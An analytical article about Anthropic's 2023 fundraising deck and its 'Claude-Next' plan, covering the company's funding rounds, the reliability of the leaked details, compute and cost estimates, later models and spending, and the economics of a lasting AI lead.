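# Anthropic's 2023 fundraising deck and its plan for "Claude-Next"

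## What the deck said and how it became known

In early April 2023, the technology news site TechCrunch published details from internal documents of Anthropic, a San Francisco developer of artificial intelligence (AI). They included a pitch deck, the slides a company uses to seek funding from investors. Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model provisionally named "Claude-Next", which would be ten times more capable than any AI at the time. Anthropic reportedly wrote in the deck that it expected companies that trained "the best 2025/26 models" to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

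VentureBeat wrote the next day that the news "may come as a shock" to readers who knew Anthropic as an "AI safety and research" company. Its article treated the plan as a sign of "industrial capture", in which a handful of firms and individuals control most of the resources and knowledge in AI.

### The company and its money before the deck

Dario Amodei, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela, who also worked there, started Anthropic with several colleagues at the beginning of 2021. VentureBeat counted nine other OpenAI employees who left with them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, lists the Amodeis and "five other co-founders", so presumably some of the nine joined as early staff. The usual explanation for the split is a quarrel over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019.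 Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, described a group disillusioned by strategic and cultural shifts, and quoted a former OpenAI employee who said the leaders' talk of safety "often seemed like just a fig leaf for business concerns". Both accounts come from journalists and people outside Anthropic, but they agree that corporate money was part of the trouble.

Anthropic soon needed a great deal of such money itself. A young company with little revenue pays its bills by selling shares in rounds, which are customarily named by letter (Series A, Series B, Series C). In each round, the company and its investors agree on a valuation, which is the value of the whole company implied by the share price. A "pre-investment" valuation excludes the cash raised in that round.

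In May 2021, Anthropic raised $124 million in a Series A led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Anthropic, 2021). Dario Amodei said the company would "concentrate on research in the immediate term". Anthropic had about 40 people when it raised a $580 million Series B in April 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led that round. According to Blockworks, he put in $500 million through FTX and its sister firm Alameda, which would be about 70% of all the money Anthropic had raised. FTX went bankrupt that November, and when the deck became news, VentureBeat noted that people were still asking whether a bankruptcy court could recover the money.

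Google invested next, and reports of the sum differ. The Financial Times reported that Google paid $300 million in late 2022 for about a tenth of the company, a figure that Data Center Dynamics and Mollman repeated. Bloomberg's *Google Invests Almost $400 Million in ChatGPT Rival Anthropic* (2023) cited an unnamed person familiar with the deal for its higher figure. The Information, a subscription news site, also reported $400 million based on one unnamed person, who may have been the same one. If Google bought a tenth of the company, $300 million implies a valuation of $3 billion and $400 million implies $4 billion, which is closer to the valuation that investors accepted in March. This only weakly supports the larger sum, because AI companies' prices were rising fast in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

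The date is better documented. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, dates the first side letter between the two companies to October 2022. Google's shares carried no votes. The regulator redacted the amounts at the companies' request, so the decision does not show how much Google paid.

Google's money brought the total to $1.0 billion or $1.1 billion, depending on the source. By late January 2023 Anthropic was already close to raising another $300 million, according to a New York Times report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT rivals Anthropic AI and Character AI reportedly chasing megabuck funding rounds* (2023). On 8 March The Information named the venture capital firm Spark Capital as the lead investor and gave a pre-investment valuation of $4.1 billion for a company "which has made very little revenue". SiliconANGLE's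 *Generative AI startup Anthropic raises another $300M, bringing its value to $4.1B* (2023) gave $4.1 billion as the value after the deal, but The Information's wording implies $4.4 billion. This round, the Series C, was still open when TechCrunch wrote about the deck. It had grown to $450 million by the time it closed in May, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research* (2023), a notice from Anthropic's law firm, Orrick.

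The $5 billion target was about five times what Anthropic had raised before the round, and the budget for Claude-Next roughly equalled that earlier total.

### The reported contents

Two technical terms recur in the reporting. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, computers run huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, to improve its predictions. Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating point operation, or FLOP. How long training takes also depends on how many operations the chips perform per second. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^14 operations per second perform 10^18 per second in total, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes them 10^7 seconds, or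 a little under four months.

The fullest surviving account outside TechCrunch is in The Memo (2023), an AI newsletter whose 11 April issue quoted the reporting at length, with its author's remarks in brackets. VentureBeat supplies the items that the newsletter left out. The table distinguishes between phrases published as quotations from the deck and points that journalists paraphrased.

| Reported item | Form in which it reached the public | Account |
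| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $5 billion over two years, to take on OpenAI | Journalists' words | VentureBeat |
| Entry into more than a dozen major industries | Journalists' words | VentureBeat |
| A "frontier model" called "Claude-Next" | Both names quoted | The Memo |
| Ten times the capability of the strongest existing AI | Journalists' words | The Memo |
| $1 billion of spending over 18 months | Journalists' words | The Memo |
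| A "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" | Quotation | The Memo |
| Training compute on the order of 10^25 FLOP | Journalists' words | The Memo |
| Clusters with "tens of thousands of GPUs" | Phrase quoted; Anthropic's reliance on them inferred | The Memo |
| Models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" | Quotation | The Memo |
| The uncatchable lead of whoever trains the best 2025/26 models | Quotation | The Memo |
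| A full commitment to commercialization since September 2022 | Quotation | The Memo |

Published accounts paraphrase the deck's sums of money, its compute figure and its tenfold gain in capability. They quote word for word only its sweeping statements about the economy and the competition. The paraphrasing matters most for the compute figure of 10^25, which was reported as several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than the biggest models of the day. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made that comparison or a journalist added it, so if it is wrong, the mistake may not be Anthropic's. The tenfold gain is also hard to interpret, because no account specifies how Anthropic meant to measure capability.

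The reporting linked the phrase about "self-teaching" to constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic had already published, so the phrase probably means something less dramatic than it sounds. In this method, developers write a short list of principles in plain language, and the model learns to follow them largely through self-improvement, with much less human labelling of good and bad answers than the usual methods need. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Anthropic was claiming a model that would redesign itself.

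GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which most developers train their models. The CMA later found that Google supplied Anthropic with computing on other makers' chips, including Nvidia's, as well as its own, and that the arrangement was not exclusive. This answers an objection in The Memo, which called the mention of GPUs odd because Anthropic had just signed up with Google's cloud service and Google makes its own chips, called TPUs.

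The sentence about 2025/26 claims less than its reputation suggests. It begins with "We believe" and names no company, although potential investors were surely meant to think of Anthropic. A "cycle" seems to mean one round of building a new generation of models, so the claim is about whether rivals could close the gap in later rounds. The dates also fit the fundraising plan. Eighteen months from April 2023 ends in October 2024, and two years ends in spring 2025, so investors would be paying for Claude-Next and then for the period leading up to the models that Anthropic expected to give their developers a lasting lead.

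### How far the reports can be trusted

VentureBeat and The Memo both depend on TechCrunch, so they are evidence of what TechCrunch published, but not that it read the slides correctly. Eric Newcomer, who writes a newsletter on start-ups and venture capital, is the only journalist known to have seen a deck independently of TechCrunch. On 22 April, he wrote in *Thinking Through the AI Hype* that he had obtained the "Series C fundraising deck" (Newcomer, 2023).

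The lines Newcomer made public are about products. Anthropic believed that within three years its AI could serve as a "1-1 tutor, coach, or therapist for anyone in the world", in any subject. It also expected AI to produce film scripts, songs and video games. Newcomer called the examples in the document "believable", though he complained in the same issue that GPT-4 wrote middling text for him.

Newcomer's account makes it very hard to doubt that the deck existed and that Anthropic was using it in the Series C. It also provides a second piece of evidence for the company's timetable, since three years from April 2023 ends in spring 2026, within the period named in the contested sentence. But the lines in his account don't include the money, the compute, or the prediction of an uncatchable lead. TechCrunch remains the only original source for all three. Newcomer may also have had a different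 version of the deck, since companies revise their slides during a funding round.

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly confirmed, denied or corrected any of the reported details. VentureBeat published no reply from the company. Anthropic was also quiet about such matters that winter. When Google's investment leaked in February, both companies declined to comment on it to Bloomberg, though they announced their cloud partnership the same day.

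No complete copy of the deck has become public, so nobody outside the company and its prospective investors can say how many slides it had, what evidence supported the prediction, or whether a slide on safety came just before or after it. A passage on the dangers of a race, if there was one, would change how the prediction reads. Still, the quotations are specific, TechCrunch printed them as the deck's own words, and the talk of a large new round matches what The Information had reported a month earlier from other sources. It is reasonable to treat the quoted phrases as genuine and the figures as probably right in substance, but to be more suspicious of the comparisons around the figures.

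### The "2022 pitch deck" of 2026

Searches for Anthropic's deck now turn up a different document. In February 2026 an investor newsletter offered its subscribers ten slides that it described as leaked. Dominguez (2026), in *Anthropic's 2022 Pitch Deck Just Leaked*, said that Anthropic had used them before its $580 million Series B, in "late 2022", when it had 100 employees, $1 billion raised, no revenue, and a waiting list of 2,500 companies. In July Dominguez (2026), in *Anthropic Raised $580M With No Product. Here Is the Deck*, repeated the story almost unchanged.

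The dating cannot be right, because Anthropic closed the Series B in April 2022 and a deck from late 2022 could not have preceded it. Before that round the company had raised $124 million, an eighth of the sum in the newsletter, and it reached $1 billion only with Google's investment at the end of the year. The headcount is also wrong for the spring of 2022, since Anthropic said it had around 40 staff when it announced the round.

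The newsletter's figures also fit the winter of 2022–23. Dominguez wrote that Anthropic's value had risen 76-fold to $380 billion, which implies a starting value of $5 billion. According to Mollman, the New York Times reported roughly that valuation in early 2023. A waiting list of companies fits the same period, because Anthropic began a limited test of its chatbot Claude in January 2023.

If the slides are authentic, they most likely date from the months around the start of 2023 and could be an early version of the Series C deck. Nobody has shown that they are authentic, or that they are the slides TechCrunch and Newcomer saw. Dominguez describes a pitch that put safety ahead of capability and promoted the team's reputation, with no mention of Claude-Next, $5 billion or the models of 2025/26. Because the dates are uncertain, the differences between that description and TechCrunch's quotations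 don't prove that Anthropic changed its pitch between 2022 and 2023.

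## The Claude-Next plan and what Anthropic then raised and built

### What "ten times more capable" could mean

Anthropic may have meant a tenfold gain in capability to refer to training compute, the model's prediction error, or the amount of useful work the model could do. These measures change at different rates. Ten times the compute reduces prediction error only slightly, and a small reduction in error sometimes makes a large difference to what a model can do.

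Compute is the easiest to count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Two are for predicting the next token and four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or roughly 3 × 10^23.

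The strongest model in April 2023 was probably GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three weeks before the deck became news. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Ten times that is 2 × 10^26, but the reported figure for Claude-Next was 10^25. If Anthropic meant ten times the compute, its two numbers agree only if it was comparing Claude-Next with models that had used about 10^24 operations.

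Researchers measure prediction error as "loss". At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls with compute according to a power law:

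L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute, used as efficiently as possible, and C_c is a constant. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10^20 times. Dario Amodei co-wrote the paper, so Anthropic was presumably not promising investors a tenth of the loss.

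With the constant that the team measured, the formula gives a loss of 1.66 at 10^24 operations and 1.48 at 10^25, a fall of 11%. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 19% to 23%. These values depend on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, but the 11% fall doesn't depend on either.

Later studies complicate the exponent but don't change this picture much. Language is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, and newer formulas include this floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds an exponent near 0.05 in nearly all studies that fit a simple power law without a floor. The exponent for the loss above the floor is about 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of that part. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024)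 compares the smaller and larger exponents and points to differences in method, since Kaplan's team left some parameters out of its count of compute and used the simpler formula. As models improve, the floor makes up more of the remaining loss, so 11% is probably generous for a model as large as Claude-Next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, also treats such laws as local fits that can change from one range of compute to another.

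Developers can also get more out of the same compute. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded from over 400 trained models that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Chinchilla used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. It scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Results like this motivate the idea of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Ten times the effective compute would have been a sensible target for Claude-Next, and Anthropic could have reached it with far less than ten times the chips.

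Chinchilla can also be used to check The Memo's guess that Claude-Next might have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10^25 operations suit a model with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens of text. With the same compute, a model with 5 trillion parameters could have been trained on only about 330 billion tokens, roughly as many as GPT-3, and most of its parameters would have been wasted.

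A model's loss is a poor predictor of how well it will do the useful work that customers pay for. In *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, Amodei recalled being surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs. Nobody at OpenAI had worked on this, and he estimated that only 0.1% to 1% of the training text was Python code.

Small differences in per-step accuracy also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so about 90% of the time, and it can take on tasks about ten times as long before its chance of success falls to one half. The reported line about automating "large portions of the economy" suggests that Anthropic wanted investors to imagine a gain of this kind. But Anthropic could not have used any scaling law of the time to predict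 how much compute such a gain would take, so it would have been extrapolating from past surprises.

### Constitutional AI and "self-teaching"

The phrase "AI self-teaching" apparently referred to constitutional AI. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how Anthropic used it to train an assistant of 52 billion parameters:

1. The researchers start with a model that people have trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They give it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help in getting into a neighbour's wifi.
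2. They ask the model to criticize its own answer according to a written principle, and then to rewrite it. In the wifi example, the model notes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and then writes an answer that advises against it. The researchers do this four times per prompt, each time picking one of 16 principles at random.
3. They train a fresh model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
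4. This model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model, which acts as the judge, picks the better one according to a principle.
5. The researchers use these choices to train a "preference model", which scores answers. They also include human judgements about which answers are more helpful.
6. The assistant then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes many answers and the training process adjusts it towards those with higher scores.

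"Self-teaching" is a fair description of how the assistant learned to avoid harm. AI made all 182,831 harmfulness comparisons, whereas the usual method needs tens of thousands of human labels. Bai and colleagues used the word "self-improvement". Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than ones trained with human feedback, and it almost never evaded a sensitive question with a stock refusal.

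But people did a lot of the teaching. They wrote the principles, the worked examples and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and they supplied all 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness. The judge also stays the same while the assistant learns, so improvements in the assistant don't improve the judge. Bai and colleagues also reported that when they trained for too long, the assistant became overly harsh or padded its answers with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

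The main objection to the phrase "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" is that, on the published evidence, it oversold constitutional AI, which changes a model's behaviour and adds little to its abilities. Bai and colleagues aimed to make a helpful model harmless without losing much of its helpfulness. One version was slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless than another, and nothing in their results would make a model ten times more capable. Anthropic could have had unpublished work in which AI feedback also taught skills. That would have been a natural next step, because the paper's wider aim was to let AI help people supervise AI, including on tasks where it might outdo them.

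By 2026 the words would have fit Anthropic's plans much better. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's securities filing that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that produces better AI.

### Was 10^25 "several orders of magnitude" more?

The reported comparison between Claude-Next's compute and "even the biggest models" of the day was wrong. Epoch AI's estimates show by how much:

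| Model | Released | Estimated operations | 10^25 is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 32 times as much |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4 times as much |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | about half as much |

"Several" orders of magnitude should mean a factor of at least a thousand. For Claude-Next to be that much larger than the largest model in the world, that model would have had to use about 10^22 operations, a thirtieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 three years earlier. The estimates for GPT-3 and PaLM are solid, because their developers published the number of parameters and tokens. OpenAI has kept those numbers secret for GPT-4, so Epoch had to work from leaks and indirect evidence. Its estimate in spring 2023 was 2.2 × 10^25 operations, with a 90% confidence interval from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. Even at the bottom of that range,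 GPT-4 had used as much compute as Anthropic planned for Claude-Next.

Readers on an online forum about AI risk noticed the problem soon after the news. One objected that the claim made no sense given GPT-4's compute. Another suggested that "today" meant a time before GPT-4 came out, when Anthropic was preparing its material or the journalist was reporting the story. This is plausible, since OpenAI released GPT-4 only in mid-March, but the comparison would still be wrong. A third reader, who thought the journalist had made a mistake, pointed out that Google's mathematics model Minerva had used about 3 × 10^24 operations by June 2022, so 10^25 would have been less than one order of magnitude more even before GPT-4.

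Two other explanations are possible, but both are guesses. The first is that Anthropic may have compared Claude-Next with its own models. Training an assistant with 52 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens would have taken about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. 10^25 is 80 times as much, or nearly two orders of magnitude, and a journalist could have turned a statement about Anthropic's biggest models into one about everybody's. The second is that someone may have got the exponent wrong. A plan for 10^26 operations would have been 40 times the compute used for PaLM and about five times that used for GPT-4, and it would have suited a billion-dollar budget better. But no account of the deck gives any figure other than 10^25.

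The most likely cause seems to be a reporting error, possibly prompted by an ambiguous slide. The error mattered because it made Anthropic's plan sound far more ambitious than anyone else's. Going by the compute figure alone, Anthropic was proposing to build a model of roughly GPT-4's size, a year or more after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.

### What a billion dollars could cover

By a rough calculation, the training run itself would have taken only a small part of the budget. Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip until 2023, can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second (312 teraFLOP/s). Real training runs fall well short of that peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The calculation assumes that Anthropic could use 40% of the peak and rented each chip for $2 an hour, both ordinary figures for the time.

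- Each chip performs 0.4 × 312 × 10^12 ≈ 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second.
- 10^25 operations therefore take 8 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 22 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per hour, that costs about $44 million.
- On 10,000 chips, it takes about 93 days.

At the same rates, $1 billion pays for about 2 × 10^26 operations. Even under less favourable assumptions of 30% utilization and $3 per hour, 10^25 operations would cost $89 million, double the earlier estimate but still less than a tenth of the budget. Newer chips reduce the cost. One reader on the forum calculated that a single H100, the A100's successor, would need only about 300 years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations, so a thousand of them could do it in about four months.

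Independent estimates fall in the same range. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million. That figure includes electricity and only the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average, which agrees with the $93 million calculated above for GPT-4. In September 2023 Amodei told Midha that the most expensive models of the day cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two.

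Some of the rest of the billion dollars would go to the many experiments and failed attempts that precede the final run, and to testing and refining the model afterwards. Cottier and colleagues put the compute for a whole project at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They also found that research staff, including their shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost of the four models they studied. Applying those ranges to a $44 million run gives a project cost of roughly $75 million to $350 million. Even the upper figure is only a little over a third of the billion.

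The reported reference to "tens of thousands of GPUs" suggests that Anthropic planned to spend the remainder on renting chips for more than the Claude-Next training run. At $2 an hour each, $1 billion pays for about 38,000 A100s running day and night for 18 months. A company with that many chips could train Claude-Next in under a month and use them the rest of the time for research, smaller models and serving customers. Buying chips would also roughly fit the reported budget, since Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times the amortized cost of the run. But Anthropic rented its computing from cloud companies.

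This makes the reported figures compatible. The billion dollars was probably the budget for most of Anthropic's technical work over 18 months, with Claude-Next as its main product. On the reported numbers, Anthropic could have reached about ten times GPT-4's compute only by spending all of the money on a single training run. That would have left nothing for salaries or experiments, so the match is probably a coincidence.

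### The money that arrived

Anthropic closed its Series C in May 2023 with $450 million, 9% of the $5 billion target and less than half of the budget for Claude-Next. Spark Capital led the round, and Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures also invested. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would use the money for its products, support for businesses that would "responsibly deploy Claude", and safety research. The announcement did not mention a frontier model, a tenfold gain or a lead over competitors.

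The large sums came from companies that sell computing. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. *What is Anthropic?* (Confino, 2023) reported that Amazon would pay $1.25 billion at once and might pay another $2.75 billion later. In return, Anthropic would do most of its work on Amazon's cloud service and use Amazon's chips, including Trainium, which is designed for training models. Google then committed $2 billion, and the South Korean operator SK Telecom had announced $100 million in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI startup Anthropic reportedly on track to deliver $850M* (2023).

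Together with the Series C, these commitments came to $6.55 billion by the end of 2023. Anthropic had planned to raise $5 billion over two years, and investors had committed more than that in less than nine months. Much of the money arrived later, and Amazon paid its remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024. But the immediate payments from Amazon, SK Telecom and the Series C investors came to $1.8 billion, enough to cover the whole Claude-Next budget.

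The deck's forecast of what Anthropic could raise was therefore too low. It is less clear whether the pitch persuaded anyone. Amazon and Google had reasons to invest that were unrelated to Claude-Next. Anthropic would spend much of the money on their chips and data centres, and both companies wanted a strong competitor to OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion.

Anthropic's revenue could not have covered the plan. In September 2023 the company told some investors that its revenue was running at $100 million a year, a tenth of the Claude-Next budget. It expected the rate to reach $500 million by the end of 2024. Three months later The Information reported a new projection of at least $850 million, without an explanation for the increase.

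### The models, and which of them was Claude-Next

Anthropic never released a model called Claude-Next and has not said which of its models, if any, came from the plan. It released three main generations of models in the 18 months to October 2024. The company did not publish their training compute, so the figures below are rough estimates from Epoch AI, which considers them speculative.

| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
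| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 4 × 10^24 | a fifth |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | three quarters |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3 × 10^25 | one and a half times |

Claude 2 is the weakest candidate for Claude-Next. It came out three months after the deck became public and before Amazon invested, and Anthropic must have started training it before the plan could have had much effect. Its estimated training compute is also less than half of the 10^25 FLOPs in the deck.

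Claude 3 Opus best fits the plan for Claude-Next. It was the largest of three models that Anthropic released together, eleven months into the 18-month period, and its estimated compute is the closest to the reported figure. In Anthropic's published comparisons, it beat GPT-4's original scores on most of the standard tests, making it the company's first model with a serious claim to be the best in the world. Some people thought its release broke an earlier assurance about restraint.

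Claude 3.5 Sonnet is another candidate. It outperformed Claude 3 Opus on most tests at a fifth of the price, and it came out within the 18 months. But Anthropic sold it as a mid-sized model, and in January 2025 Amodei wrote that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That is far less than a billion-dollar flagship project would cost, though close to the $44 million calculated above for 10^25 operations. When Anthropic launched 3.5 Sonnet, it promised a larger Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of 2024 but never released it. If Anthropic built a model on the scale of the deck's budget, it may have been 3.5 Opus, but the company has not explained what happened to that model.

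"Claude-Next" was most likely a placeholder in a sales document for whatever large model came next, which turned out to be Claude 3 Opus. If so, the plan's compute figure was about right, but Anthropic had not achieved the tenfold gain by October 2024. Unless the estimates are badly wrong, none of the released models had ten times GPT-4's compute.

Measuring useful work gives a more favorable result. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long software tasks can be, in hours of human work, before a model fails half of them. In its 2025 measurements, GPT-4 managed tasks of about five minutes, Claude 3 Opus did barely better, and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed just under 20 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reached about an hour, more than ten times GPT-4's figure. By this measure, Anthropic did build a model ten times more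 capable than the best of April 2023, about four months late. However, the measure did not exist when Anthropic wrote the deck, and other measures give different dates.

Amodei's public forecasts of cost rose faster than Anthropic's spending on individual models. In his conversation with Midha, he expected several companies to have models costing "on the order of $1B" in 2024 and several billion dollars, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016. At that rate, it would not reach $1 billion until around the start of 2027. The models Anthropic was selling in October 2024 had cost far less than $1 billion to train.

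### Spending in 2026 and a legal threshold at 10^25

Anthropic's costs have since grown far beyond the sums in the deck. The registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026 includes its accounts for the first half of the year. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in that period, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that $5.6 billion of this was spent in the second quarter. At that rate, Anthropic spent the equivalent of the whole Claude-Next budget every 16 days, and of the $44 million for a run of 10^25 operations about every 17 hours.

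These costs include both serving customers and building models, and press accounts differ on the split. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and computing costs for research and development at $9.7 billion. Together, these figures exceed the company's total compute bill, so the $9.7 billion probably includes salaries and other research expenses. If nearly all of the $2.4 billion was compute, the company spent about $6.5 billion on computing for research and training.

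Customers now cover most of Anthropic's costs, unlike in 2023. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.3 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $693 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explained that the net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting charge, because notes that investors can convert into shares had risen in value. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in all and still had $131 billion, which is 26 times what it sought in the deck.

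Anthropic has promised even more to its suppliers. An amendment of 10 November put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion and Kahn's of up to $750 billion are lower, apparently because they include fewer of the leases. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. Amodei has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. The plan in the deck carried a similar risk on a far smaller scale, but with investors' money rather than customers'.

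The figure of 10^25 operations has since become a legal threshold in the European Union. Under the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more operations than this in total. The developer must notify the European Commission, and can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

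Nothing suggests that lawmakers took the number from Anthropic. They wanted a threshold that would cover the most capable models of 2023, and 10^25 is a round number just below the estimates for GPT-4. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at that scale. Claude 3 Opus is probably one of them, but its estimated compute is so close to the threshold that an error of 40% would put it below.

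## The argument that leading AI companies could become impossible to catch

In the published quotations, the deck concludes that companies with the best 2025/26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The only premise quoted is that the models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". That isn't enough to establish the conclusion, because a company could automate a large part of the economy and still have competitors who do the same six months later.

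The following argument would fill the gap. It is reconstructed from the deck's wording, Amodei's later remarks and economists' work on AI markets.

1. The best models earn far more than the rest.
2. Their developers spend the earnings on the next model, which costs much more than the last.
3. Strong models speed up AI research, so whoever has the strongest model improves fastest.
4. Followers cannot make up the difference with outside capital, copied methods or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

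The argument involves two feedback loops. In one, sales pay for better models, which bring in more sales. In the other, better models do better research, which produces better models. Either loop could create a lasting lead without the other. For example, a company that used its strongest model only for its own research would earn nothing from it but might still pull ahead. But neither loop creates a lasting lead if rivals can catch up by copying or spending, so the argument depends most on its claim about followers.

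### Do the best models earn far more?

Developers pay for training once and can then serve each extra customer cheaply, so their average cost falls as sales grow. They can also adapt one model to many industries. For these reasons, Vipra and Korinek concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several.

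That explains why the market might have few sellers, but not why the best model would earn much more than the second best. Amodei argues that business customers value even small improvements in the best models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said that 99% of consumers would hardly care if a model went from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry, but that it might be worth ten times more to a drug company like Pfizer.

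Price competition is the problem. In the Bertrand model, two firms sell identical products and each can supply the whole market. Each gains by charging slightly less than the other, so they keep cutting prices until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. At that price neither firm recovers what it spent on training, so if each had spent $1 billion on its model, each would lose the full amount.

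To Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, the AI market of September 2024 looked close to this. They used a ranking in which people compare the answers of two models. A lead of Δ points translates into the following chance that people prefer the higher-ranked model's answer:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 17 points, which means it would be expected to win about 52% of head-to-head comparisons. OpenAI had also cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 18 months. A year earlier, the same economists had described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead, but by the time of their second paper, 14 companies had models that ranked above the original GPT-4.

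Korinek and Vipra did not think this settled the matter. Digital platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a few survivors earned monopoly profits. AI developers have similar economies of scale, and their customers are also slow to switch. The comparison is imperfect, though, because chatbot users gain little when others join, unlike users of a social network.

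Amodei has a different reply. Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he expected AI to resemble cloud computing, with "three, maybe four" large providers whose margins are not astronomical but not zero. He referred to the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to supply and the price adjusts. In its simplest version, with n identical firms and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, the price exceeds the unit cost by

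(a − c) / (n + 1)

where c is the unit cost and a is the highest price that any customer would pay. With three firms, the price settles a quarter of the way from c to a. The model suits an industry whose firms must order data centres well in advance, and Amodei added that AI models differ from each other more than cloud services do.

Amodei's equilibrium is a good answer to the worry that competition will wipe out all profit, but a poor defence of the deck, because three or four companies all earn enough to keep going. Patel also pointed out that a lab's margin depends on how good the alternatives are, and that a lab might keep its profits for only two months if it stopped training new models.

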